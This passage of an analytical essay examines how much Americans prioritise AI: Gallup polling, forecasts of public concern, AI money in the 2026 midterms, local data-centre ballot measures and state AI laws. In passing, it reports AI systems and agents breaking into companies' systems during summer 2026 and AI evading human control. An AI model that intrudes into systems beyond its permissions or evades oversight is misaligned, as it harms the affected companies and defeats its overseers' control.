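| February | under 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 20 | under 0.5 |
| March | under 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 14 | 5 |
| April | 1 | 2 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| May | under 0.5 | 1 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
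| June | under 0.5 | 3 | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| July | under 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 3 |
| August | 1 | 2 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| September | 1 | 1 | 13 | 10 | 7 |

Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults between 1 and 19 July, and after weighting, only about three of them gave an answer about technology. A change from "under 0.5%" to 1% can mean that about six more people mentioned it.

In September, 18 categories ranked above technology, led by the government and poor leadership at 30%. Another 15 tied with it at 1%, including crime, terrorism, abortion, and the environment and climate change. Politicians campaign on all four, so an issue can score 1% and still matter in politics. Respondents can name more than one problem, but most name only one or two, and September's answers added up to 133%.

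### What Gallup's category leaves out

Some people who worry about AI are probably counted in other categories. A worker who expects a chatbot to replace her might say "jobs", and a man who blames a data centre for his electricity bill might say "the cost of living". Someone angry that Congress has not regulated AI might say "the government". The technology category may also include people who were thinking of smartphones or social media rather than AI.

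Few people who had AI in mind could have been counted under jobs, because so few people named jobs. If everyone who said "unemployment" or "jobs" in September had been thinking of AI, the total for AI would have been about 2%. In June, when 3% named jobs, it would have been at most about 4%. More could have been counted under the cost of living. If one in ten of the people who named that in September had data centres in mind, they would have added 1.3 points, but nobody has measured that share.

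Worry about AI does not seem to be showing up in polls as worry about unemployment. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds*, a report on the same survey by the local radio station WOWO, says this is nearly double the level of 2017, when Gallup first asked. But most of the worried workers still had their jobs, and the share of Americans who called unemployment or jobs the country's main problem stayed between 1% and 3% from January to September 2026, with no upward trend.

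The wording of the question also makes people less likely to name AI. Gallup asks about the most important problem facing "this country today". A person who thinks AI could kill everyone in 2040 can reasonably answer "inflation", because the danger they see from AI is still years away.

The words "this country" in Gallup's question may also exclude local complaints. Jones reports in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) that seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data centre in their area, and 48% are strongly opposed. Strong opposition is a better sign of salience than ordinary concern, since people who feel strongly are more likely to go to a meeting or vote on the issue. But no more than 1% of Gallup's respondents named energy as the country's main problem in any month from January to September. Many opponents may see a data centre as a problem for their town rather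 than for the country.

### Polls that list the issues

AI should do better when pollsters list it as an option, because people only have to recognise it. In the poll by *The Argument*, which did list it, 6% of registered voters put AI among their top two issues. Since each voter chose two, AI received about 3% of all the choices. In Gallup's September survey, technology received about 0.75% of all the answers (1 out of 133). By this rough measure, AI did about four times as well on the list, although the polls covered different populations and were three months apart.

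AI can rank low even when voters choose from a list. When Cygnal asked respondents to pick what drove their vote in the November midterms, AI came last at 1%. Voters may think an issue is important without choosing a candidate because of it.

The headline on Jain's report of the poll said that a quarter of voters thought AI could end humanity and "don't care". But that 25% would include a voter who is worried about AI and more worried about rent and her mother's hospital bills.

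Allowing for rounding, at most about 11% of the voters who thought extinction likely (27% of the sample) put AI in their top two. Of the 6% of all voters polled who ranked it that high, about two-thirds did not think extinction likely, though rounding means the true share could be anywhere from under half to more than four-fifths. Many of the people who care most about AI as a political issue must therefore have reasons other than extinction, such as jobs.

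Jain and Yank-Jacobs thought the danger would remain theoretical to voters until they saw AI affecting their own lives. The poll found that voters would support far-reaching measures, such as guaranteed jobs or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor-in-chief, cautioned that people have not thought through what such measures would involve, and that their support might depend on whether the payment was $15,000 or $50,000. She said public opinion on AI was still forming, so nothing about it was stable.

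Issues get far higher numbers when people rate each one separately than when they have to choose among them. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, eight in ten adults said human control of AI was highly important, but they could say the same of every other goal on the list, while a voter naming a top two can include AI only by leaving out something else.

### Why a worried voter might leave AI out

Voters have little reason to choose a party based on AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, few Americans in the Associated Press-NORC poll thought either major party had an advantage on AI, although 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. By contrast, Gallup asks each September which party could better handle the problem the respondent has just named, and in 2025, 40% chose the Democrats and 38% the Republicans, while about a fifth saw no difference or had no opinion. People who name AI may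 not know which party to vote for, unlike most people who name prices or immigration.

Some people also feel that nothing they do will matter. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own, and he imagined self-driving trucks running day and night. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity. But of AI's future he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He is only one person, and reporters choose memorable interviewees, but his answer shows how someone can fear both unemployment and killer robots without making AI a voting issue. Downs similarly wrote that people avoid thinking about problems that threaten them too much.

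### The AI harms people put first

The harm that ranks first depends on whether pollsters ask people to rate each harm or choose among them. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, adults rated protecting workers and keeping AI under human control almost equally important. Most also considered it highly important to limit environmental harm and to help the economy grow. When Politico's pollsters asked people for their single biggest concern, electricity costs and blackouts each ranked above job losses.

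Jobs are near the top in both kinds of question, and public opinion about them is more one-sided than on most questions about AI. In the Pew survey that WOWO cites, 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, and only 5% expect more. The fear has also spread to people who once felt safe from automation. The share of college graduates who worried that technology could make their own job obsolete rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, as ChatGPT came into use.

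Ratings of human control are harder to interpret, because someone who rates it as extremely important may be thinking of a chatbot that gives a child dangerous advice, an autonomous weapon, or human extinction. Polls that ask people to choose one harm usually leave extinction off the list, so they can't show how it would rank against electricity bills. *The Argument*'s result suggests that extinction would rank low for most voters, including many who expect it.

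### What forecasters expected

Several groups of forecasters have predicted how many Americans would name technology as the main problem. These forecasts are easier to test than most predictions about public opinion because Gallup publishes the figure every month.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one such test, in which AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast a list of AI developments for the end of 2025. Most of the 421 forecasters came through its posts on X and its newsletter, and 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI. They were also unusually pessimistic, with three-quarters giving more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction.

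The forecasters' median prediction was that 2% of Americans would name technology. The actual share rose from about 0.4% a year earlier to 0.625%, a much smaller increase than they expected. A few forecasters guessed more than 5%, and some of them expected job losses and concern about AI safety to attract far more public attention.

The same forecasters overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI but underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

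This suggests that pessimists don't always underestimate the public. Yudkowsky and Hobbhahn expected little useful reaction, but these forecasters, most of whom also thought AI might be catastrophic, expected three times as much attention as there was. Epoch AI's article cautions against reading too much into the error, since many forecasters probably picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

The result of 0.625% is also less precise than it looks. The rule for Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* was to average Gallup's latest four monthly readings, but Gallup doesn't publish an exact figure for shares under 0.5%. One month at 1% and three at 0.5% average 0.625%, so whoever calculated the result seems to have counted "under 0.5%" as 0.5%. If so, the true average was probably lower. The same method gives 0.75% for June to September 2026.

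An early copy of the Manifold market gave a 51% chance that the answer would be above 1%. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one, were closer. Their latest estimate for *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* was 1.15%. Another market listed on the Manifold page gave a 51% chance that AI would rank at least as high as abortion in Gallup's poll in 2028. This would be a much lower bar than it sounds, because technology and abortion were both at 1% in September 2026.

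Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, came third in the AI Digest survey. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she too had overestimated public attention in 2025. Her median forecast for Gallup's share in December 2026 was 2%, with a 20th percentile of 1% and an 80th of 7%. September's reading of 1% is at the bottom of that range. She called the share an awkward measure and would have preferred AI's median rank among issues, but she knew of no regular polling on it.

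| Who forecast | Date forecast for | Share naming technology | Gallup's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median of 421 people | End of 2025 | 2% | 0.625% |
| Metaculus, latest estimate | End of 2025 | 1.15% | 0.625% |
| Cotra | December 2026 | 2% (1% to 7%) | 1% in September 2026 |
| Metaculus, estimate in August 2025 | January 2028 | 19.3% | Not yet known |
| Metaculus, estimate in July 2026 | January 2028 | 11.7% | Not yet known |

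The forecasts for 2028 are much higher. In August 2025, Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) estimated that 19.3% would name AI or technology in January 2028. By July 2026 the estimate had fallen to 11.7%. The number of forecasters shown on the page also fell, from 136 to 96, so some of the drop may reflect a change in who was forecasting.

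Forecasters who expected a lower figure argued that the public was focused on the economy, immigration and the government, and that all technology issues together had stayed under 0.5% despite three years of AI news. They also argued that even the biggest issues get modest scores when people can name several, with one forecaster listing inflation at 9%, immigration at 14% and democracy at 5%.

At 11.7%, technology would be about level with the economy in general, which 11% named in September 2026. Technology's share would have to double about every four and a half months to rise from 1% to 11.7% in sixteen months. McGuire's prediction that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 election requires an even larger rise.

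Such a rise would be unusual, but it has happened with other problems. The share of Americans who named immigration rose from 10% in January 2026 to 20% in February, then fell to 8% by May. The share who named war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February to 8% in April and fell to 3% by July, before rising again. If an AI crisis produced a similar peak, the January 2028 forecast would probably come true only if the crisis happened in the few months before or had effects that people kept noticing.

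Metaculus forecasters have also tried to date the change, in *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States* (2023), which opened in May of that year. Its test for mainstream concern must have been stricter than a majority saying they are worried, because Monmouth had found 55% worried about a threat to humanity's existence four months earlier.

During 2025, Metaculus forecasters kept moving back the date when they expected concern about AI to become mainstream, and each time it was about a year away. In February the median was January 2026. In July it was 26 April 2026, and forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the date would be later than early October 2027. By the autumn the estimate was 8 December 2026.

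### Before and after the break-ins

The break-ins disclosed in July 2026 were the first serious test of whether the public forgets AI incidents. Gallup finished its July interviews on the 19th, three days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems, so nearly all of them took place before the public could have heard about it. The August interviews began on the 3rd, after OpenAI and Anthropic had each linked break-ins to their own AI systems.

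The share who named technology rose from under 0.5% in July to 1% in August and stayed at 1% in September. The incidents may have had a small effect, because the share had not been 1% two months in a row earlier in 2026. But it also reached 1% in December 2025 and April 2026, when there had been no comparable break-in, so the rise may be chance.

The surveys rule out a large surge in the share of Americans who name AI as the country's main problem. If the August and September surveys each had about 1,000 respondents, together they would put the true share at about 1%, give or take half a point before weighting. By comparison, 5% of Americans named war in the Middle East in March, up from almost none a month earlier. AI systems breaking into companies had no comparable effect on people's answers.

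Other measures rose more, although their earlier readings are from months before the break-ins.

| What people answered | Before the break-ins | After the break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is the most important problem, Gallup | Under 0.5%, July 2026 | 1% in August, 1% in September |
| AI is among three events that could cause human extinction, Existential Risk Observatory | 24%, December 2025 | 34%, after summer 2026 |
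| There should be more regulation of AI, Navigator Research | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 |
| AI is moving too fast | About 60% of registered voters, Fox News, January 2026 | 64% of adults, Associated Press-NORC, September 2026 |

Only the Existential Risk Observatory's result shows a clear jump, and its question measures what comes to mind when people think about extinction rather than what they consider urgent. Some of the ten-point rise may also have come before July, because the gap between its two surveys includes the first half of 2026, when Gallup and Quinnipiac had already found Americans becoming more negative about AI.

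Answers to the question about pace changed least. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, 27% thought AI was developing at about the right pace and 8% thought it was developing too slowly, close to the 3 in 10 and 6% that Fox News had found in January. The polls differ in population and wording, but a bigger change would still have been likely if the break-ins had alarmed a large part of the country. Most people already thought AI was moving too fast, and the break-ins gave them another reason to think so.

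Gallup's two readings since the break-ins are equal, so the small rise had lasted until September, although it was so small that a fall would have been hard to measure. In Hobbhahn's scenario, people forget a deadly AI incident within a week. Twelve weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, the Los Angeles Times still carried a report describing AI evading human control as a more pressing concern than before. Company leaders were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, Trump was resisting one, and data centres had become an issue in major election campaigns.

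New events kept the subject in the news, so that coverage doesn't show that people remembered the break-in itself, and October polls about AI measured the effect of all the events together. Schubert had expected the public to fear AI incidents more than oil spills because one AI incident suggests that others will follow. The autumn of 2026 is consistent with this, but the follow-up events happened so close together that nobody can tell how quickly concern would have faded without them.

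Gallup's polls suggest that most Americans are still focused on problems other than AI. One commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* thought Yudkowsky had been wrong and there had been a fire alarm for AI after all, but a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense would have gotten people to act.

If the Existential Risk Observatory repeats its question to a similar sample in 2027, and no larger incident happens first, the result will be a better test of whether people forget. If the share who mention AI has fallen back to about 24%, much of the increase was probably a temporary effect of the news. If it is still around 34%, the summer's incidents may have changed what Americans think could end the human race, even if they still tell Gallup that the country's main problem is the government or prices.

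## What public concern has changed in elections and laws

Political scientists have long studied how far governments follow large majorities whose members mostly pay attention to other things, like the majority that supports binding AI rules.

### When governments follow opinion

Paul Burstein's *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) reviewed earlier studies and found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of their tests. The effect was stronger on salient issues, and it held up when researchers accounted for parties and interest groups. Legislators may lose the next election if they defy voters on an issue the voters are watching, but the risk is much lower on an issue that few of them follow. The companies that a new law would affect follow the issue even when few voters do.

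If Burstein is right, the public is likely to have some influence on AI policy, but less than the size of its majorities suggests. His three-quarters figure may also be too high for an issue like AI, because scholars tend to study issues prominent enough for pollsters to ask about.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page were more pessimistic in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which a LessWrong reader cited to argue that even 40% agreement about an AI takeover would achieve little. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They then estimated the separate influence of people on middle incomes, people on high incomes and organised interest groups.

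When high earners' support and interest groups' positions were held constant, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most middle-income people wanted it. The chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among high earners rose from one in five to four in five. Interest groups also had their own influence.

The main criticism of this result is that people on middle and high incomes usually want the same things, which makes it hard to determine statistically whose opinion affected policy. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. High earners got their way on 53% of those. Middle-income people may therefore often get what they want, if only because richer people want it too.

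That criticism is about income, so it doesn't weaken the finding about interest groups, which matters more for AI. It also doesn't affect another of Gilens and Page's findings, that governments rarely change policy. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only 43% of the time. By this measure, people who want new AI rules should expect to lose more often than not, even with a larger majority than they have.

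### What voters said about AI in 2024 and 2026

McGuire called AI policy "a total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election. The Republican platform that year did promise to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Few of his voters can have chosen him for this major change in AI policy.

Voters still hadn't firmly linked AI to a party by the spring of 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump, would have done a better or worse job than he had in each of eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, the largest share for any of the eight. AI regulation also had the smallest gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who thought she would have done better, but that gap was still 65 points.

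By November 2026, most voters had a low opinion of AI. In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, about six in ten said it would do more to hurt society, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026). The NBC exit poll put the figure at two-thirds, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports. How much this affected their votes depends on the question:

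| What voters answered | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI drove their vote | Cygnal, in Mills | 1% |
| AI and data centres were the most important issue in their vote for Congress | New York Times/Siena, October | Under 1% |
| AI was a "crucial" factor | AP Voter Poll, in Los Angeles Times | About 25% |
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | National exit poll | 56% |
| The cost of living was a crucial or major factor | AP Voter Poll, in Los Angeles Times | About 90% |

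The New York Times/Siena figure comes from the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, and the 56% from the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Cato, a think tank that favours light regulation, had a reason to choose figures that make AI look unimportant. But it also reports that 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

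The higher figures come from questions that let voters rate every issue separately. Even on these questions, about half of voters in the AP poll called high prices crucial, twice the share who called AI crucial. Cato reports that AI ranked last in several NBC exit polls.

AI could still have changed a result even if the lower figures are right. Each voter who switches candidates moves the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. If AI drove the votes of 1% of the electorate, and all of them would otherwise have chosen the opponent, it moved the margin by two points. That could decide a close race, but most of those voters were probably already leaning towards the candidate they chose.

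Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election. Mills reports that respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters who hadn't based their choice of candidate on AI were still happy for the winners to act on it.

### What the political committees bought

Much of the money spent on AI in the midterms went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund, wanted light national rules. Public First, which received money from Anthropic and from people worried about AI safety, wanted stricter ones. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that the two networks disagreed most over whether Congress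 should pass a single national law that overrides state laws.

Leading the Future, which favors lighter AI regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, NDTV Profit reports. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 won. These win rates of 85% and 59% mainly reflect which candidates each group chose to support, rather than a voter preference for lighter regulation. Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and had little record on AI, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

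White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the committees funded by AI and cryptocurrency companies together and found that their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The committees spent $74.7 million on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on one race, the Ohio Senate contest, so AI money made up only a small part of the losing total.

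The AI industry's biggest clear loss was in South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, backing the Republican senator Darline Graham. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Some Republicans backed by Public First had also lost.

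The industry's best result came earlier, in a June primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's popular AI safety law, lost the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He lost even though Public First spent $15 million on his behalf, nearly twice as much, according to NDTV Profit.

After that victory, many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor, said he would give no more. By the end of that month, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described committees changing their tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Both networks largely stayed out of the general election contests, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). The backlash therefore changed the industry's spending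 before the November election.

Campaign spending did not guarantee a candidate's support either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

### Whether AI decided any race

Several Democrats who campaigned against data centres or technology companies won. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" for helping to attract them and secure tax breaks, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). Gina Hinojosa made data centres a central issue in Texas and defeated Governor Greg Abbott. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel campaigned on his record of writing state AI laws and unseated a Republican congressman.

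Some winners took this as an instruction from voters. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, called the results an "early tremor" of a larger upheaval over AI. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Climate Power, a campaign group, published a Hart Research exit poll giving Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. But a lead on an issue doesn't show that the issue won any votes, since people who already prefer a party tend to prefer it on most subjects.

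CBS News (2026) described the election, which Democrats won, as a referendum on Trump. Voters who called the economy bad backed Democrats, and most voters said that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran had been the wrong decision. These views explain the wins in Ohio and Texas without AI as a factor. They also explain a Democrat's victory in the Kansas Senate race, where AI committees had spent only $81,000.

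The Ohio exit poll shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. CBS News (2026) reported on election night that people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Brown, as did those who rated the economy badly. Suppose Denise, the invented bus driver, lives in Ohio and votes for Brown because she trusts him on health insurance, then tells the interviewer that she doesn't want a data centre near her home. She would appear in the results as an opponent of data centres who backed Brown, even though she would have voted for him if nobody had proposed building one.

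Most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News. For these voters, at least, opposition to a data centre did not outweigh party loyalty.

In South Carolina, the size of the swing also counts against AI as the main cause. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024. Graham received 46.5% of the vote, so the Democrat, Annie Andrews, can't have beaten Graham by more than 7 points. If the margin was close to that, the state moved about 25 points in two years. Even if AI had persuaded 3% of all voters to switch from Graham to Andrews, it would account for only 6 of those points. Andrews did campaign on technology, but her proposals included protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, which have little to do with extinction.

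AI may have influenced what candidates said more than who won. Abbott and Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic candidates, told a panel reported on by Mills that he took this as a sign of public pressure, though he hadn't seen the candidates' private polls. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the election results don't reflect the shift they shared.

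Analysts could test the effect on votes by comparing places where a company had proposed a data centre with similar places where no company had. If AI affected votes, Democrats should have gained more in the first group. Analysts can't make that comparison with a national exit poll, however large its sample.

### Local votes on data centres

Republicans who opposed data centres could vote against them on local ballot measures without changing their choice of party. Opponents of development won 40 contests on 3 November. Voters approved a restriction or a statement of opposition in 27 of these and rejected a proposal that would have helped construction in the other 13. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts five complete bans and twelve partial ones among the 27. By 13 November, opponents had won 46 of the 47 measures decided that year, according to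 McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

These results are too lopsided to be due to chance, but the places that voted were not typical. Local opponents often have to collect signatures to force a vote, so measures tend to appear where opposition is already organised. Ohio alone accounted for 21 of the successful restrictions, as Cato points out, and some of these only changed zoning or required an extra approval.

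Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions voted in much the same way, according to Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University. The polls had predicted this, which makes the measures the clearest case of public opinion about AI turning directly into law.

Opposition to data centres is much weaker evidence about fear of catastrophe. Brent Buchanan, the head of Cygnal, said that people in his focus groups described data centres as "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some apparently wondered whether the buildings would be used for surveillance. Other voters worried about electricity and water. A town's ban on data centres also doesn't make the AI inside them safer, and the company can build elsewhere.

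State governments were slower to act. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to pause permits until November 2027 for data centres that use 20 megawatts or more, but the Democratic governor vetoed the bill. At least 21 of the state's towns and cities have passed similar restrictions, Common Dreams reports.

### California's veto in 2024

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first important test for a law aimed at preventing AI catastrophe. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if they neglected their duties and the model caused a disaster. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

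Poll results depended heavily on who paid for the poll. Three surveys of Californians by the AI Policy Institute, which supported the bill, found between 59% and 70% in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favour and 46% against, after describing the bill as creating a new state agency to determine how companies could develop AI. Both sponsors described the bill one-sidedly, so true support probably lay somewhere in between. A governor who wanted to veto the bill could cite the Chamber's poll.

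In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller models could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He did not discuss polls. OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms and several of California's Democratic members of Congress had lobbied against the bill. His stated reasons may have been sincere, but the episode is close to what Gilens and Page would predict. The bill's organised opponents cared a great deal about it, and most of its supporters had probably first heard of it from a pollster.

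Public support may still have made it harder for Newsom to do nothing. He appointed a group of experts to advise on rules, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, Senate Bill 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It has no shutdown requirement or special liability for disasters, the provisions companies had fought hardest.

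### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Senators rewrote the ban to tie it to federal money for broadband, and its supporters then tried to save it by cutting it to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

A YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposed the ban, found that voters were against it by about three to one. The Senate's decision to remove the ban matched public opinion, but senators were less united than the vote makes them look. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, but several others had supported it until it was clear that it would fail. After that, they had no reason to go on record in favour of an unpopular measure.

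The senators who defeated the ban had other support besides the polls. Republican governors and a bipartisan group of state attorneys general had written to Congress to defend their states' right to make laws. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who proposed removing the ban, had first negotiated a compromise. She said she abandoned it because it might let technology companies keep exploiting children, artists and conservatives. She was defending particular groups with organised advocates, whose pressure differs from general worry about AI.

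The vote helped people worried about catastrophe mainly indirectly, by removing a ban that would have stopped states from enforcing laws like Senate Bill 53. Senators preserved those powers mostly for other reasons, such as child safety and states' rights.

The White House kept opposing state AI laws after the 99 to 1 vote. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal lawyers to challenge those laws, and in March 2026 his administration published a national framework that McGuire says focused on overriding state rules. Neither step needed a vote in Congress. Presidents can do a good deal by order and lawsuit, so an unpopular policy is easier to revive than the 99 to 1 vote suggests.

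### A voluntary accord and binding state laws

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterms, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce the agreement. By relying on voluntary commitments, Trump took the minority position in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, in which voters preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by about three to one.

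Polls may still help to explain why the president signed even a voluntary accord. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of his handling of AI in an Associated Press-NORC poll that ended the day before he signed. But AI agents had also been breaking into other companies' systems all summer, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for a slower pace. Any of these could have prompted the accord. A voluntary agreement would have let him show that he was responding without accepting the regulation he opposed.

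If the accord was meant to satisfy voters, it doesn't seem to have worked, since majorities in Georgia and nationwide still favored more regulation in the October polls.

State laws are the strongest evidence that public concern has had some effect. In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which Bores had sponsored, after legislators agreed to amend it. The state finalised the text in 2026. From January 2027 the law will require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it will fine those who don't. Unlike the national accord, the law imposes binding duties that concern disasters.

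New York's law also shows the limits of what states have done. The version the legislature first passed would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul wanted the law to follow California's more closely, and the final version relies on disclosure instead. Public opinion doesn't explain that change, because disclosure and a ban on dangerous releases are both popular. Companies, however, objected far more to the ban.

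The number of bills is a poor measure of how much states are doing. State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, according to McGuire, but these ranged from simple disclosure rules to bans on new data centres. Most bills never become law, and few of the enacted ones address losing control of AI.

### Members of Congress who talk about losing control

By the summer of 2026, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of control over AI, according to a count by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. That is about 7% of the 535 members, up from a handful in early 2023. The count shows that more politicians are willing to raise the subject in public, but not how many of them believe the danger is serious.

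Far fewer have proposed to do anything about it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models for government testing, including tests for loss of control. Bernie Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence. None of these proposals has become law.

Wiener and Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws, will be in the new Congress. Politicians now also mention extinction in ordinary campaign speeches. On election night Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, complained that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that their own AI risked human extinction, NDTV Profit reports. MIRI's leaders would once have expected such a remark to embarrass a politician. Ossoff made it part of an attack on the rich, which is probably why it worked in a victory speech.

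### Stopping a proposal and passing a law

Public concern about AI has been most effective at stopping proposals. Towns blocked data centres, and the Senate dropped an unpopular ban on state AI laws. Attempts to create new rules have either failed, as Senate Bill 1047 did, or succeeded only after lawmakers removed the parts that companies most opposed.

American institutions favour whoever wants to keep things as they are. A federal law has to pass both houses, usually with 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and then avoid a presidential veto. Opponents need to stop it at only one of these points. After the midterms, Leading the Future's spokesman warned supporters of regulation that nothing would pass without those 60 votes. The industry can therefore block laws as well as the public can, as it did in Sacramento in 2024.

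People concerned about AI also seem to need allies with more specific interests. Governors defended their own powers in 2025, and residents tried to protect their water and keep their electricity bills down in 2026. People who fear extinction have no such local grievance, so a bill written for them has to rely on legislators who are already convinced.

The midterm results make it harder for either side to pass a federal AI law. From January 2027, Democrats will control both houses, so a law that overrides state AI rules will need their support. A binding safety law will need Trump's signature or two-thirds of each house. Cato expects the debate to stall in Washington and new laws to come from the states instead. That would leave the country with disclosure rules in a few large states and voluntary promises everywhere else, unless an AI disaster makes senators fear voters more than they fear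 the industry.
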